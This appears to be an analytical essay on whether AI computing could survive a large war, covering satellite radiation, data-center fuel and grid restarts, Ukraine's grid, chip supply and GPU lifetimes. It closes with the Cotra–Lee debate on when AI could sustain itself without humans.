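The Commission calculated how long some more recent satellites would last after nuclear explosions, assuming that each could withstand twice the radiation it would naturally receive during its mission. After a 20-kiloton burst at 200 kilometers, a weather satellite 800 kilometers up would fail in about 30 days. A 500-kiloton burst at the same height but closer to the magnetic equator would disable it in about one day, and a five-megaton burst in the same place would do so in a few hours. Astronauts on the International Space Station would probably die within hours of the largest burst.

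The Commission acknowledged that these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The danger also depends heavily on where the weapon explodes. If it explodes near the magnetic equator, the electrons stay in a small volume close to the Earth, where they are most intense. At higher latitudes they spread through a much larger volume, so a weapon of 100 kilotons or less over the northern United States would be less dangerous to satellites in low orbit.

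Companies have begun to put AI hardware in low orbit. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans a cluster of satellites carrying its own AI chips about 650 kilometers up, with the first prototypes due in 2027. In Google's radiation tests, the memory in its AI chip began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose the company expected over five years in orbit.

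That margin is comfortable in peacetime, but only a little larger than the one the Commission assumed. After a large burst near the magnetic equator, such satellites might last days or weeks. Launching replacements wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have to fly through the same belt until it faded. More shielding would help, but it adds weight to every launch.

Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, would be much safer. They are far from any likely explosion, and their builders already protect them against a harsher natural environment. The Commission expected most to survive unless the weapon was very large or the satellites were near the end of their working lives. They would still depend on ground stations, where E1 could damage the computers and a blackout could cut off the power. A damaged satellite may need constant instructions from those stations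 to keep working.

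## How long could data centers run after the power grid failed?

An electromagnetic pulse or a bombing campaign could black out a region and leave most of its AI chips intact. A typical data center could then run at full load for a day or two, until its diesel ran out. If the operators switched off 99 percent of the machines, the same diesel could last for months.

### The first minutes

When the grid fails, batteries take over in a fraction of a second and keep the computers running while the diesel generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. But the batteries often don't power the cooling, and TechTarget, a technology publication, warns that high-performance computers may stop working within seconds once they start to overheat. More than 15 to 30 minutes of battery power is therefore rarely worth installing.

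Dense AI racks leave even less time. If all the heat from a 100-kilowatt rack went into 100 liters of water, the water would warm by about 14 degrees Celsius every minute. If a site's generators didn't start, it would shut down almost at once.

### How long the diesel would last

A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. A large generator turns roughly 37 percent of that into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about 0.27 liters. For a site that draws 100 megawatts:

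100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour = 648,000 liters a day

Data centers commonly store enough fuel for one or two days. For this site, two days of fuel is about 1.3 million liters. After that, the site would need about 22 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 liters. The campus at New Carlisle, which can draw about 1,200 megawatts including cooling, would need a tanker every five or six minutes.

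Suppliers could probably deliver enough diesel to one site in a local blackout, but they could not do so for every site. Running all the sites in Epoch AI's database on diesel at full load would take about 127 million liters a day, roughly a fifth of normal US diesel consumption. Hospitals, water utilities and the armed forces would want the same fuel.

In August 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council ordered more backup power for critical infrastructure, with at least two weeks of fuel, according to an article by Wang Nengquan on the Chinese site Huxiu. A 100-megawatt data center would need about 9 million liters of fuel to run for two weeks.

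Using less electricity would be much easier. If the operators cut the load from 100 megawatts to one, 1.3 million liters of diesel would last up to 200 days, or somewhat less because big engines waste fuel at low output. One megawatt is enough for eight AI racks and their cooling, and a frontier model needs only one rack. If a small generator powered only that rack, the fuel would last more than four years, although diesel spoils in storage unless someone filters and treats it.

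### Water and the first unrepaired fault

Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water. A site that removed 100 megawatts of heat this way alone would use about 3.5 million liters of water a day, more than five times the volume of diesel it would burn. City water pumps need electricity too, so the site might run out of water before it ran out of fuel. Sites that cool with fans and sealed pipes avoid this problem but use more power on hot days.

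The generators themselves would also break down. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, complains that planners often treat backup power as perfectly reliable and worry only about fuel. In *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, researchers found that a single well-maintained generator has only an 80 percent chance of lasting through a two-week outage. If generators fail at a steady rate and nobody repairs them, the chance that one lasts for *t* days is:

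0.8^(t ÷ 14)

That gives a generator a 62 percent chance of running for 30 days, a 24 percent chance of running for 90 days and about a 0.3 percent chance of running for a year. An unattended generator would probably do worse, because someone has to change its oil and filters every few weeks.

Spare generators help a great deal, but they often have the same weaknesses as the main ones. A reliability specialist named Fairfax told Data Center Knowledge that generators played a part in 45 to 65 percent of outages at data centers with one spare. Fairfax blamed wear from starting cold engines as fast as possible, as well as bad fuel, which can stop every engine that draws on the same tank.

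A site with a couple of hundred generators and a very small load could run them one after another, so its fuel would probably run out before the generators wore out. It would still need a few people to start each engine.

### Power sources that don't need the grid

On-site gas plants don't need tankers, but they depend on a pipeline. At 38 percent efficiency, a 100-megawatt site burns about 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day, far too much to keep in ordinary tanks. Another NREL analysis estimated that gas generators would get through 97.3 percent of typical American outages, compared with 94.7 percent for diesel. But pipelines usually keep working in those outages, whereas in a war an enemy can attack them. In October 2025, Russian strikes on compressor and treatment stations temporarily cut Ukraine's gas output by 40 to 60 percent, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from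 the Polish research institute OSW.

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or pipelines, but their output is small and uneven, and smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years. Most rooftop systems also shut off when the grid fails, unless the owner has bought equipment that lets them run without it. A hospital in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr has such a system, with solar panels and 30 kilowatt-hours of batteries that keep the intensive care unit and operating rooms going for several hours. The same batteries would run one AI rack and its cooling for 15 minutes.

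Hydropower may be the best source of electricity in a long blackout. Hydroelectric plants need no fuel and few staff, and they can start with very little outside power. But large dams are obvious targets. Russia has destroyed more than 40 percent of Ukraine's hydropower capacity, according to the Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026). An enemy would have little reason to attack a small plant in a remote valley.

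A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuelings, but most reactors shut down when they lose the grid because they have nowhere to send their power. A day after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off around 15 megawatts of heat, and its pumps need electricity from outside or from diesel generators to carry that heat away. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima in Japan knocked out the diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

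Some reactors can instead reduce their output and power only their own equipment. In principle, such a reactor could also supply a data center next door. The reactor would need trained operators the whole time.

### How much AI has its own power plant

Very little AI could run without the grid today, but the amount is growing fast. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas used permits and satellite images to identify plans for 59 American data centers to generate their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. By mid-2026 only four projects were producing power, about 2 gigawatts in total. Three-quarters of that was at xAI's Colossus sites near Memphis, which had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines. Stargate Abilene had another 360 megawatts, just over a third of what the campus can draw.

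Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also gives 2 gigawatts, for gas plants at data centers worldwide. That is about a tenth of the power capacity of the sites in Epoch AI's database. Those sites hold a little less than half of the world's AI computing, so perhaps 5 percent of the world total had its own power supply.

Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction. By September, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power equipment.

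Developers are building their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take up to seven years in parts of Virginia. They aren't preparing for war, and many intend to connect to the grid later. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Vantage has run a Virginia data center entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 but plans to join the grid eventually. If it keeps the turbines after that, it will be better prepared for a blackout than most of its competitors.

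Even a small part of one of these plants could keep an AI system running. Each of Abilene's ten turbines produces about 36 megawatts, enough for 300 racks with cooling. Meta plans to power a data center in El Paso with 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts each, and each generator could run three racks. The table shows roughly what it would take to run one rack, assuming 100 kilowatts for the computers and 20 for cooling.

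| Source | What one rack would need |
|---|---|
| Diesel | 780 liters a day, so a 30,000-liter tanker would last 38 days |
| Gas | About a quarter of the output of one 450-kilowatt generator |
| Solar with batteries | About 960 kilowatts of panels if winter sun gives the equivalent of three hours of full output a day, plus 1,900 kilowatt-hours of batteries for a 16-hour night |
| Hydropower | 1.4 cubic meters of water a second, falling 10 meters |

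A town, a farm cooperative or a mine could supply any of these. Losing a country's whole grid would shut down most of its AI industry, but probably not every AI system there.

### Why a dead grid is hard to restart

Most power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. If the whole grid is down, operators have to do a *black start*, beginning with the few plants that can start without outside power. These are usually hydroelectric plants or small turbines with their own diesel engine or battery.

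The first plant sends power along a single line to a larger station, which uses it to start its own equipment. The operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. Adding too many at once slows the generators until they shut off automatically, while adding too few can let the voltage on a long, lightly loaded line rise high enough to damage equipment. The operators restore several separate areas, called islands, this way, then match their timing and join them together.

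Operators can restart a collapsed grid quickly if its equipment is undamaged and neighboring grids can supply power. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in April 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning, using hydropower and connections to France and Morocco.

The longer the grid is down, the harder it is to restart. The switches in a substation run on batteries that typically last for hours, and once those are flat, someone has to drive there with a generator. Mobile phone masts also run out of battery within hours, so control rooms lose touch with their crews. The crews' trucks need fuel from depots that themselves need electricity. Gas-fired power stations depend on pipelines, and some pipeline compressors run on electricity from the same grid. In Texas in February 2021, emergency power cuts shut down some gas facilities, which left power stations with even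 less fuel.

### Replacing transformers

An attack can also destroy equipment that crews can't repair. The worst losses would be large transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity leaving a power station and lower it again near customers. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order.

In mid-2025, American buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Data centers contribute to the shortage by competing with utilities for factory slots.

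Much of the wait for a replacement transformer is time spent in a queue. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER magazine that smaller suppliers could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He profits from transformer sales, so this may be optimistic. A wartime government could shorten the wait by taking nearly finished units that were meant for other buyers, including new data centers. A few spares might arrive in weeks. If a war destroyed hundreds of transformers, or hit the factories, the government could not get enough replacements by taking other buyers' orders.

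### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia's campaign against the Ukrainian grid is the best available test of how a modern power system holds up under years of attack. Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts how Russia began large missile attacks in October 2022 on the high-voltage substations that connect the grid, then shifted to power stations in 2024.

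The next table combines figures from three sources, which may not all count capacity in the same way. The figures up to October 2025 come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025), and the January figure comes from the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*. The last figure comes from the Ukrainian energy minister, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*.

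| Date | Available generating capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 gigawatts |
| After the first year of war | 19 gigawatts |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 gigawatts |
| Before winter 2024–25, after repairs | 15 gigawatts |
| October 2025 (forecast) | 17.6 gigawatts |
| January 2026 | About 11 gigawatts |
| August 2026 | 12 gigawatts |

Some of the generating capacity Ukraine lost in the first year was at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russia seized. Since then, capacity has gone up and down as crews rebuilt plants and Russia hit them again. Demand reached 18 gigawatts in January 2026, about 7 gigawatts more than the country could supply. Parts of Kyiv lost power for 17 hours a day or more. In 2025, Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

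Even so, *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) points out that Ukraine's power system as a whole did not collapse that winter. By early April, workers had rebuilt 4 of the 9 gigawatts of generating capacity that Russia had destroyed since the autumn, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026).

Heavy attacks resumed this autumn. Strikes on the night of October 13 seriously damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. In November, the head of DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, said many damaged power stations would stay offline into next summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026).

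A data center in Ukraine would have had many long outages but also some grid power on most days, enough to recharge batteries and save diesel. That is much easier to handle than a continuous blackout lasting months.

### What made repair possible

Ukraine had living, experienced crews to repair its grid, and more than 14,000 energy workers took part in last winter's repairs. Mukhina (2026), in *Now on the 1,657th day*, reports that DTEK's crews restored electricity to more than 900,000 homes in a single week this September. The IEA thinks it helped that Ukrainian companies kept engineers on staff instead of hiring contractors, and that they had stored parts near where they would need them. The work is dangerous because Russia often strikes the same site twice in quick succession. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reports that some equipment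 is damaged again before crews can finish the first repair.

OSW notes that drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility and that crews can usually fix the damage within about half a day. Simple barriers such as sandbags, nets and concrete walls cut damage from indirect hits by about half, according to the IEA. These barriers would give almost no protection from a nearby nuclear explosion.

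Much of the rest came from abroad. More than 40 countries sent generators, transformers and other equipment last winter. Ukraine's neighbors supplied about 20 percent of its electricity then, and nearly half of February's imports came from Hungary. Ukraine also has no working oil refinery, so it imports almost all its petrol and diesel. Those imports rose sharply that winter, apparently because so many people were running generators.

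A full nuclear exchange would take away most of this help. Many of the factories that make large transformers are in the United States, Europe and China, and so are many of the likely targets. Neighboring countries might have no power to spare or no working lines to send it through. Ukraine lost its capacity over years and had time to rebuild between attacks. A nuclear exchange could destroy more capacity in an hour and kill many of the people who know how to repair the grid.

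Demand would also fall, because ruined factories and empty cities use no electricity. Survivors could restore some power without rebuilding the national grid by running a single dam or gas plant for the towns around it, as operators do in the early stages of a black start. That local grid might have a few hundred kilowatts to spare for an AI system, if people decided the system was worth the power.

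Countries outside the war would be better off still, because their grids would keep running unless they relied on imported fuel or on spare parts from the countries that had fought. Brazil, for example, gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower and could keep much of its grid going without imported fuel.

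## How long would existing chips last if fabrication stopped?

A country like Brazil might keep its electricity through a war in the northern hemisphere, but it couldn't make new AI chips. Nearly all of them come from a few factories in East Asia. If those factories stopped, every AI system would depend on existing chips. Perhaps half of these would still work after seven years, and a careful owner could keep a small number running for decades.

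### How an AI chip is made

A chip starts as quartz, which smelters turn into silicon metal. Chemical plants purify the silicon, and other firms melt it in crucibles made of very pure quartz, much of which is mined around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They pull a single large crystal from the melt and saw it into thin discs called wafers. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, China makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal, and five firms make 90 percent of the wafers.

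A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer one layer at a time. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and etch away or add material. They repeat this dozens of times over about three months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that print with it.

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92 percent, a figure from a 2021 study. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62 percent, based on production capacity in 2024. The two may define "most advanced" differently. Either way, AI depends heavily on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

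An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips. Only three firms make it. SK Hynix has about 57 percent of the market, and Samsung and the American firm Micron share the rest. Akimitsu's index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares, is 4,174 for this market, which implies shares of about 22 and 21 percent for the other two (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174). The two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, therefore supply nearly four-fifths of this memory.

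The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative of similar scale or quality. Technicians test the finished part before it goes into a server.

Losing any one of these steps would stop chip production. A country with a working fab but no packaging plant, for example, would produce wafers it couldn't turn into usable chips.

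### New fabs outside Taiwan

The best-documented new fabs are TSMC's in Arizona, where the company plans to invest $265 billion. The first has produced chips in large numbers since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That fab uses a 4-nanometer process from the same family TSMC uses to make Nvidia's H100 and B200.

The other Arizona fabs are much further behind. TSMC finished the second building in 2025 and aims for large-scale production there in the second half of 2027. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company would start moving equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, but gave no date for production.

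Packaging in Arizona is at an even earlier stage. TSMC began early construction work on its first packaging plant there only in 2026. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with the American firm Amkor to expand packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors outside Taiwan. But a customer would have to rework a design meant for TSMC before either could make it, because each company's process has its own design rules. Their fabs also rely on ASML and the same few wafer suppliers. All this new capacity would help in a war confined to Taiwan, but much less in a nuclear war, since the United States and South Korea would probably be among the targets.

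### What war does to a fab

Taiwan's major fabs are on its west coast, less than 100 miles from mainland China, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). Many military targets are near industrial areas, so Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully.

A power failure can also stop a fab that hasn't been hit. The machines run day and night, so a sudden outage can ruin wafers that are partway through the process, and engineers then have to clean and recalibrate the equipment. When Texas cut off power to Samsung's fab in Austin in February 2021, the plant needed more than a month to return to normal.

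Fabs also need a constant supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts. Before 2022, two Ukrainian companies made about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that many lithography lasers need. Both stopped production when Russia invaded. Chipmakers were able to get through the shortage with stockpiles and other suppliers because other trade continued. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off many supplies at once. Engineers might also stay home or flee, and some of what they know has never been written down.

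In 2023, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting firm, considered a direct Chinese assault on Taiwan very unlikely. It thought a conflict would at best disrupt the transport links that Taiwan's chip plants depend on, and at worst destroy all of the plants (Taipei Times, 2023).

### How much supply a war over Taiwan would remove

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of the most advanced processors by 62 percent and of less advanced ones by 31 percent. In a blockade, it estimates that production of advanced electronics such as smartphones would fall by 60 percent. In a war between the United States and China, production outside China would fall by 75 percent, because China would stop exporting its own chips and the fighting would disrupt shipping. The war would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of its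 output.

These estimates assume that no one uses nuclear weapons, that neither power strikes the other's homeland and that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific. They also assume that production falls in line with the supply of chips. Stockpiles could make that fall smaller, but a missing part with no substitute could make it much larger.

Stopping the supply of Taiwanese chips wouldn't switch off existing ones, and the United States already has most of the world's AI computing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion of Taiwan would harm the West's AI much more than China's, because the West depends more on Taiwanese chips. That may be true of the race to build larger systems.

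### Stopped jobs and dead chips

The high failure rates people quote for AI chips mostly come from training runs, in which thousands of chips work together and one fault can stop them all. The chip often still works after such a fault. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from fatal ones that require a reset, repair or replacement.

Very large clusters stop often even if their parts last for years. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, each with a network link that lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the first link would fail after about 26 minutes.

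Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta experiences a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. That is 80 a day, or about 0.29 a year for each GPU. In a separate job on about 32,000 GPUs, faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 32 percent of the interruptions. The rest had causes such as software bugs, cables, storage drives and maintenance. If the same share applied to the larger cluster, GPUs and their memory would fail at a rate of about 9 percent a year, and a restart would have fixed some of those faults.

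Meta's older log for its Llama 3 model, from 2024, gives nearly the same number. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. GPU faults caused 148 of the stops and memory faults another 72, according to Compute Law Blog. Those 220 faults work out to about 9 percent a year. SpaceDaily calls this an annual failure rate, which could mislead readers into thinking that 9 percent of the chips died.

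*From Detection to Recovery* also covers a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. That is about 22 failures per 100 GPUs per year, again counting failures rather than dead chips.

Records of replaced parts are better evidence. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2018, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. That is a GPU loss rate of about 0.8 percent a year, though one failure is too few for a precise rate. The team had also rejected weak GPUs in stress tests beforehand.

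IBM fared much worse, with hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and many failures that needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). At those rates, an owner who could make no repairs would lose 22 to 46 percent of the hardware in the first year. The failure rates probably include many parts besides GPUs.

Newer chips may also be less reliable. *Leto* cites *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the A100s, perhaps because they have more memory. The average GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, but staff had to clear many of the errors by resetting a GPU or restarting a server, and one such recovery took 23 hours.

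Well-cooled machines with competent staff would plausibly lose 1 to 10 percent of their GPUs a year. Whole servers could fail at a rate of 30 percent a year or more if nobody repaired them.

### How chips wear out

Engineers describe chip failures over time with a "bathtub curve". Some chips fail early because of manufacturing defects, and the rest fail at a low, fairly steady rate until they start to wear out and the rate climbs. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the start of that climb at about 7 to 10 years of operation.

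Three kinds of wear affect transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. In bias temperature instability, voltage causes electric charge to collect in a transistor's insulating layer, which makes the transistor switch more slowly. Fast-moving electrons also damage this layer. The third kind of wear occurs when the insulation breaks down completely and current leaks through it. A fourth kind, electromigration, affects the wires between transistors. Current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens or two wires touch.

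Slower transistors don't necessarily make a chip useless. In one model that Babu and colleagues describe, the effect of bias temperature instability grows with time raised to the power 0.17, so it would be only about 1.5 times as large after ten years as after one. Errors appear when a signal arrives too late for the chip's clock, so an owner could often fix them by slowing the clock.

Heat and current matter a great deal for electromigration. Black's equation estimates how long a wire lasts on average:

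mean time to failure = (A ÷ Jⁿ) × e^(E ÷ kT)

J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to move an atom. A and n depend on the wire. For copper, n is between 1 and 2 and E is 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, cooling a wire from 80 to 60 degrees Celsius makes it last about six times as long. Halving the current as well at least doubles its life again. A whole GPU would gain less, because the equation doesn't cover other causes of failure.

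The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran 18,688 GPUs for about six productive years, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) found that their reliability depended strongly on cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks at the GPUs in the lowest and coolest third of the cabinets. After six years, more than 90 percent of the GPUs nearest the cold air still worked, compared with a little over 60 percent of those highest up. The average losses were about 1.8 and 8.5 percent a year, respectively.

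Many of Titan's failures occurred outside the chips. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links the two main types of failure to failing resistors on the circuit boards. A skilled technician with a soldering iron might be able to repair such a board, but not a worn-out processor.

### Physical life and accounting life

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it. By 2023 the largest cloud companies assumed a life of about six years for much of their equipment, though Amazon assumed five for its servers, according to theCUBE Research. The investor Michael Burry called stretching these periods "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). He thinks two or three years is realistic for AI chips, while Nvidia defends four to six.

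That dispute is largely about how long a chip stays profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that each new generation does more work per watt, so a data center with limited power may replace old chips that still function. If the fabs stopped, owners would have no newer chips to switch to and would keep using the old ones until they broke.

Some critics also say heavily used GPUs physically last one to two years, three at most. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* repeats this claim, which comes from an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's post quoting what seems to have been a paid interview. Google says some of its own AI chips have run at full use for eight years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which came out in 2020. These companies have an interest in making their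 chips look durable, but the Titan data also contradict a three-year limit.

### Calculating the decay

If chips fail at a steady rate and nobody makes new ones, the number left after *t* years is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number at the start, and λ is the yearly failure rate. The time until half have failed is 0.693 ÷ λ.

| Yearly failure rate | Half remain after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
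|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose a war destroyed every AI chip in the United States and China, leaving the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s elsewhere. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, about 230,000 would still work after 20 years. At 30 percent, only about 4,200 would still work, enough to run a couple of hundred copies of a frontier model.

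The formula overestimates how many chips survive over long periods because it leaves out the rise in the failure rate at the end of the bathtub curve. If the annual failure rate were 10 percent for the first ten years and 30 percent for the next ten, about 1.8 percent of the 1.7 million chips, or roughly 31,000, would remain after 20 years.

By the same calculation, a rack of 72 GPUs could run a model that needs eight of them for about 22 years at an annual failure rate of 10 percent, or a little over 7 years at 30 percent. The rack's other parts would also have to last that long.

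### Making the chips last longer

The easiest way to lower the failure rate is to use the chips less. Transistors age faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and when they spend more of their time under stress, according to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). After a war, an owner with few users could run the chips slowly and keep them cool. Switching them on and off often would be a mistake, because repeated heating and cooling can crack solder joints.

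Owners could also take spare parts from dead machines. The cluster that Cao and colleagues built had 16 servers, each with eight GPUs and two CPUs, and it needed eight replacement parts in a year. If every broken part had disabled its server and nobody had replaced any, the servers would have failed at about 50 percent a year, and half would have been gone in about 17 months. If the owner had moved working parts between servers, the CPUs would have run out first. Five of the 32 CPUs failed that year, about 16 percent, so half the servers could have kept running for more than four years. The GPUs would have lasted much longer, and ordinary servers elsewhere could supply more CPUs.

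Salvaged chips can together run models far too big for any one of them. A V100 GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory can't hold a model with 70 billion weights. Cao and colleagues split such a model across as many as 80 GPUs, each of which did one stage of the calculation and passed the result on. Their cluster produced about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. But old chips need far more electricity than new ones for the same work.

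Storing most of the chips could help even more. Some of the wear from bias temperature instability reverses when the voltage is off, as *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) explains, and a chip that isn't running has no current to move its metal atoms. Sealed bags with a drying agent would protect it from corrosion. If an owner runs *n* chips and replaces each failure from a store of S spares, the store lasts for:

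years = (1 ÷ s) × ln(1 + sS ÷ λn)

Here *s* is the yearly failure rate in storage. Nobody seems to have published this rate for AI chips, so the 1 percent used here is a guess. With eight GPUs running and 64 in storage, the spares would last about 59 years if running GPUs failed at 10 percent a year, and about 24 years at 30 percent. That is roughly three times as long as running all 72 from the start. Storing the spares would also delay wear-out, because each would be nearly new when it started running.

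The owner would have to store whole trays of equipment, since the GPUs are attached to circuit boards. Other parts may not keep as well as the chips. Some capacitors dry out, rubber seals harden, and flash drives can lose their data after years without power. Fans and pumps wear out in use. Network equipment seems fairly durable by comparison. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba that work out to yearly failure rates of about 0.7 percent for network links and 0.6 percent for switches.

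Spare parts can't fix every failure. At Meta, a bug in the manufacturer's software caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. Salpekar and colleagues also describe servers that kept running but produced wrong numbers. Seven such machines caused 37 interruptions, and engineers took from several hours to several days to find the cause.

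## Could AI systems maintain themselves without people?

Every method of making a supply of chips last longer requires swapping trays, soldering boards and working out which server is producing wrong numbers. In 2026, people do almost all of this work. Robots may soon take over some of it, but technicians are only a small share of the people a data center depends on, who also include workers in power plants, chip factories and mines.

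### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of that dependence in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical equipment, such as the chips, the factories and power plants that make and power them, and the robots that build and repair all of this.

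Just to keep running, such AIs would need robots that could repair and eventually replace generators, cooling systems and buildings. To grow, they could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch chips, and build new data centers and power sources. In the long run they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as solar storms.

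An AI that knew how to run a power plant would still need robots to do the physical work. If people had always done that work, there might be too few robots to take over when the people died. Cotra doubts that the supply of robots would lag behind AI's abilities by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would automate as soon as they could.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence measures automation by what would happen to an industry's output if all its workers vanished. In every major industry today, output would fall to zero. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but without people the machines would sit idle. Cotra uses *adequacy* to mean the point at which machines alone could produce something, however slowly. A barely self-sufficient AI population would need adequacy at every step of making and running AI, because one missing step could stop it.

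Cotra has in mind a disaster like a plague, which kills people but leaves every factory standing. A war would also wreck many of the factories, so AI systems that could outlive a plague might still fail after a war. For some time after AI first met this definition, a war might still destroy both people and AI systems.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and more likely than not will happen within ten. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and has followed self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

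The longer AI systems depend on people to maintain them, the greater the risk of losing both to a war. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war large enough to ruin industry everywhere is 1 percent a year. The chance of such a war coming before self-sufficient AI would be about 10 percent if that AI arrived in ten years, and about 40 percent if it took 50.

### Hands, brains and upkeep

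Humanoid robots already exist, but most are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make robots already in warehouses far more capable through a software update alone.

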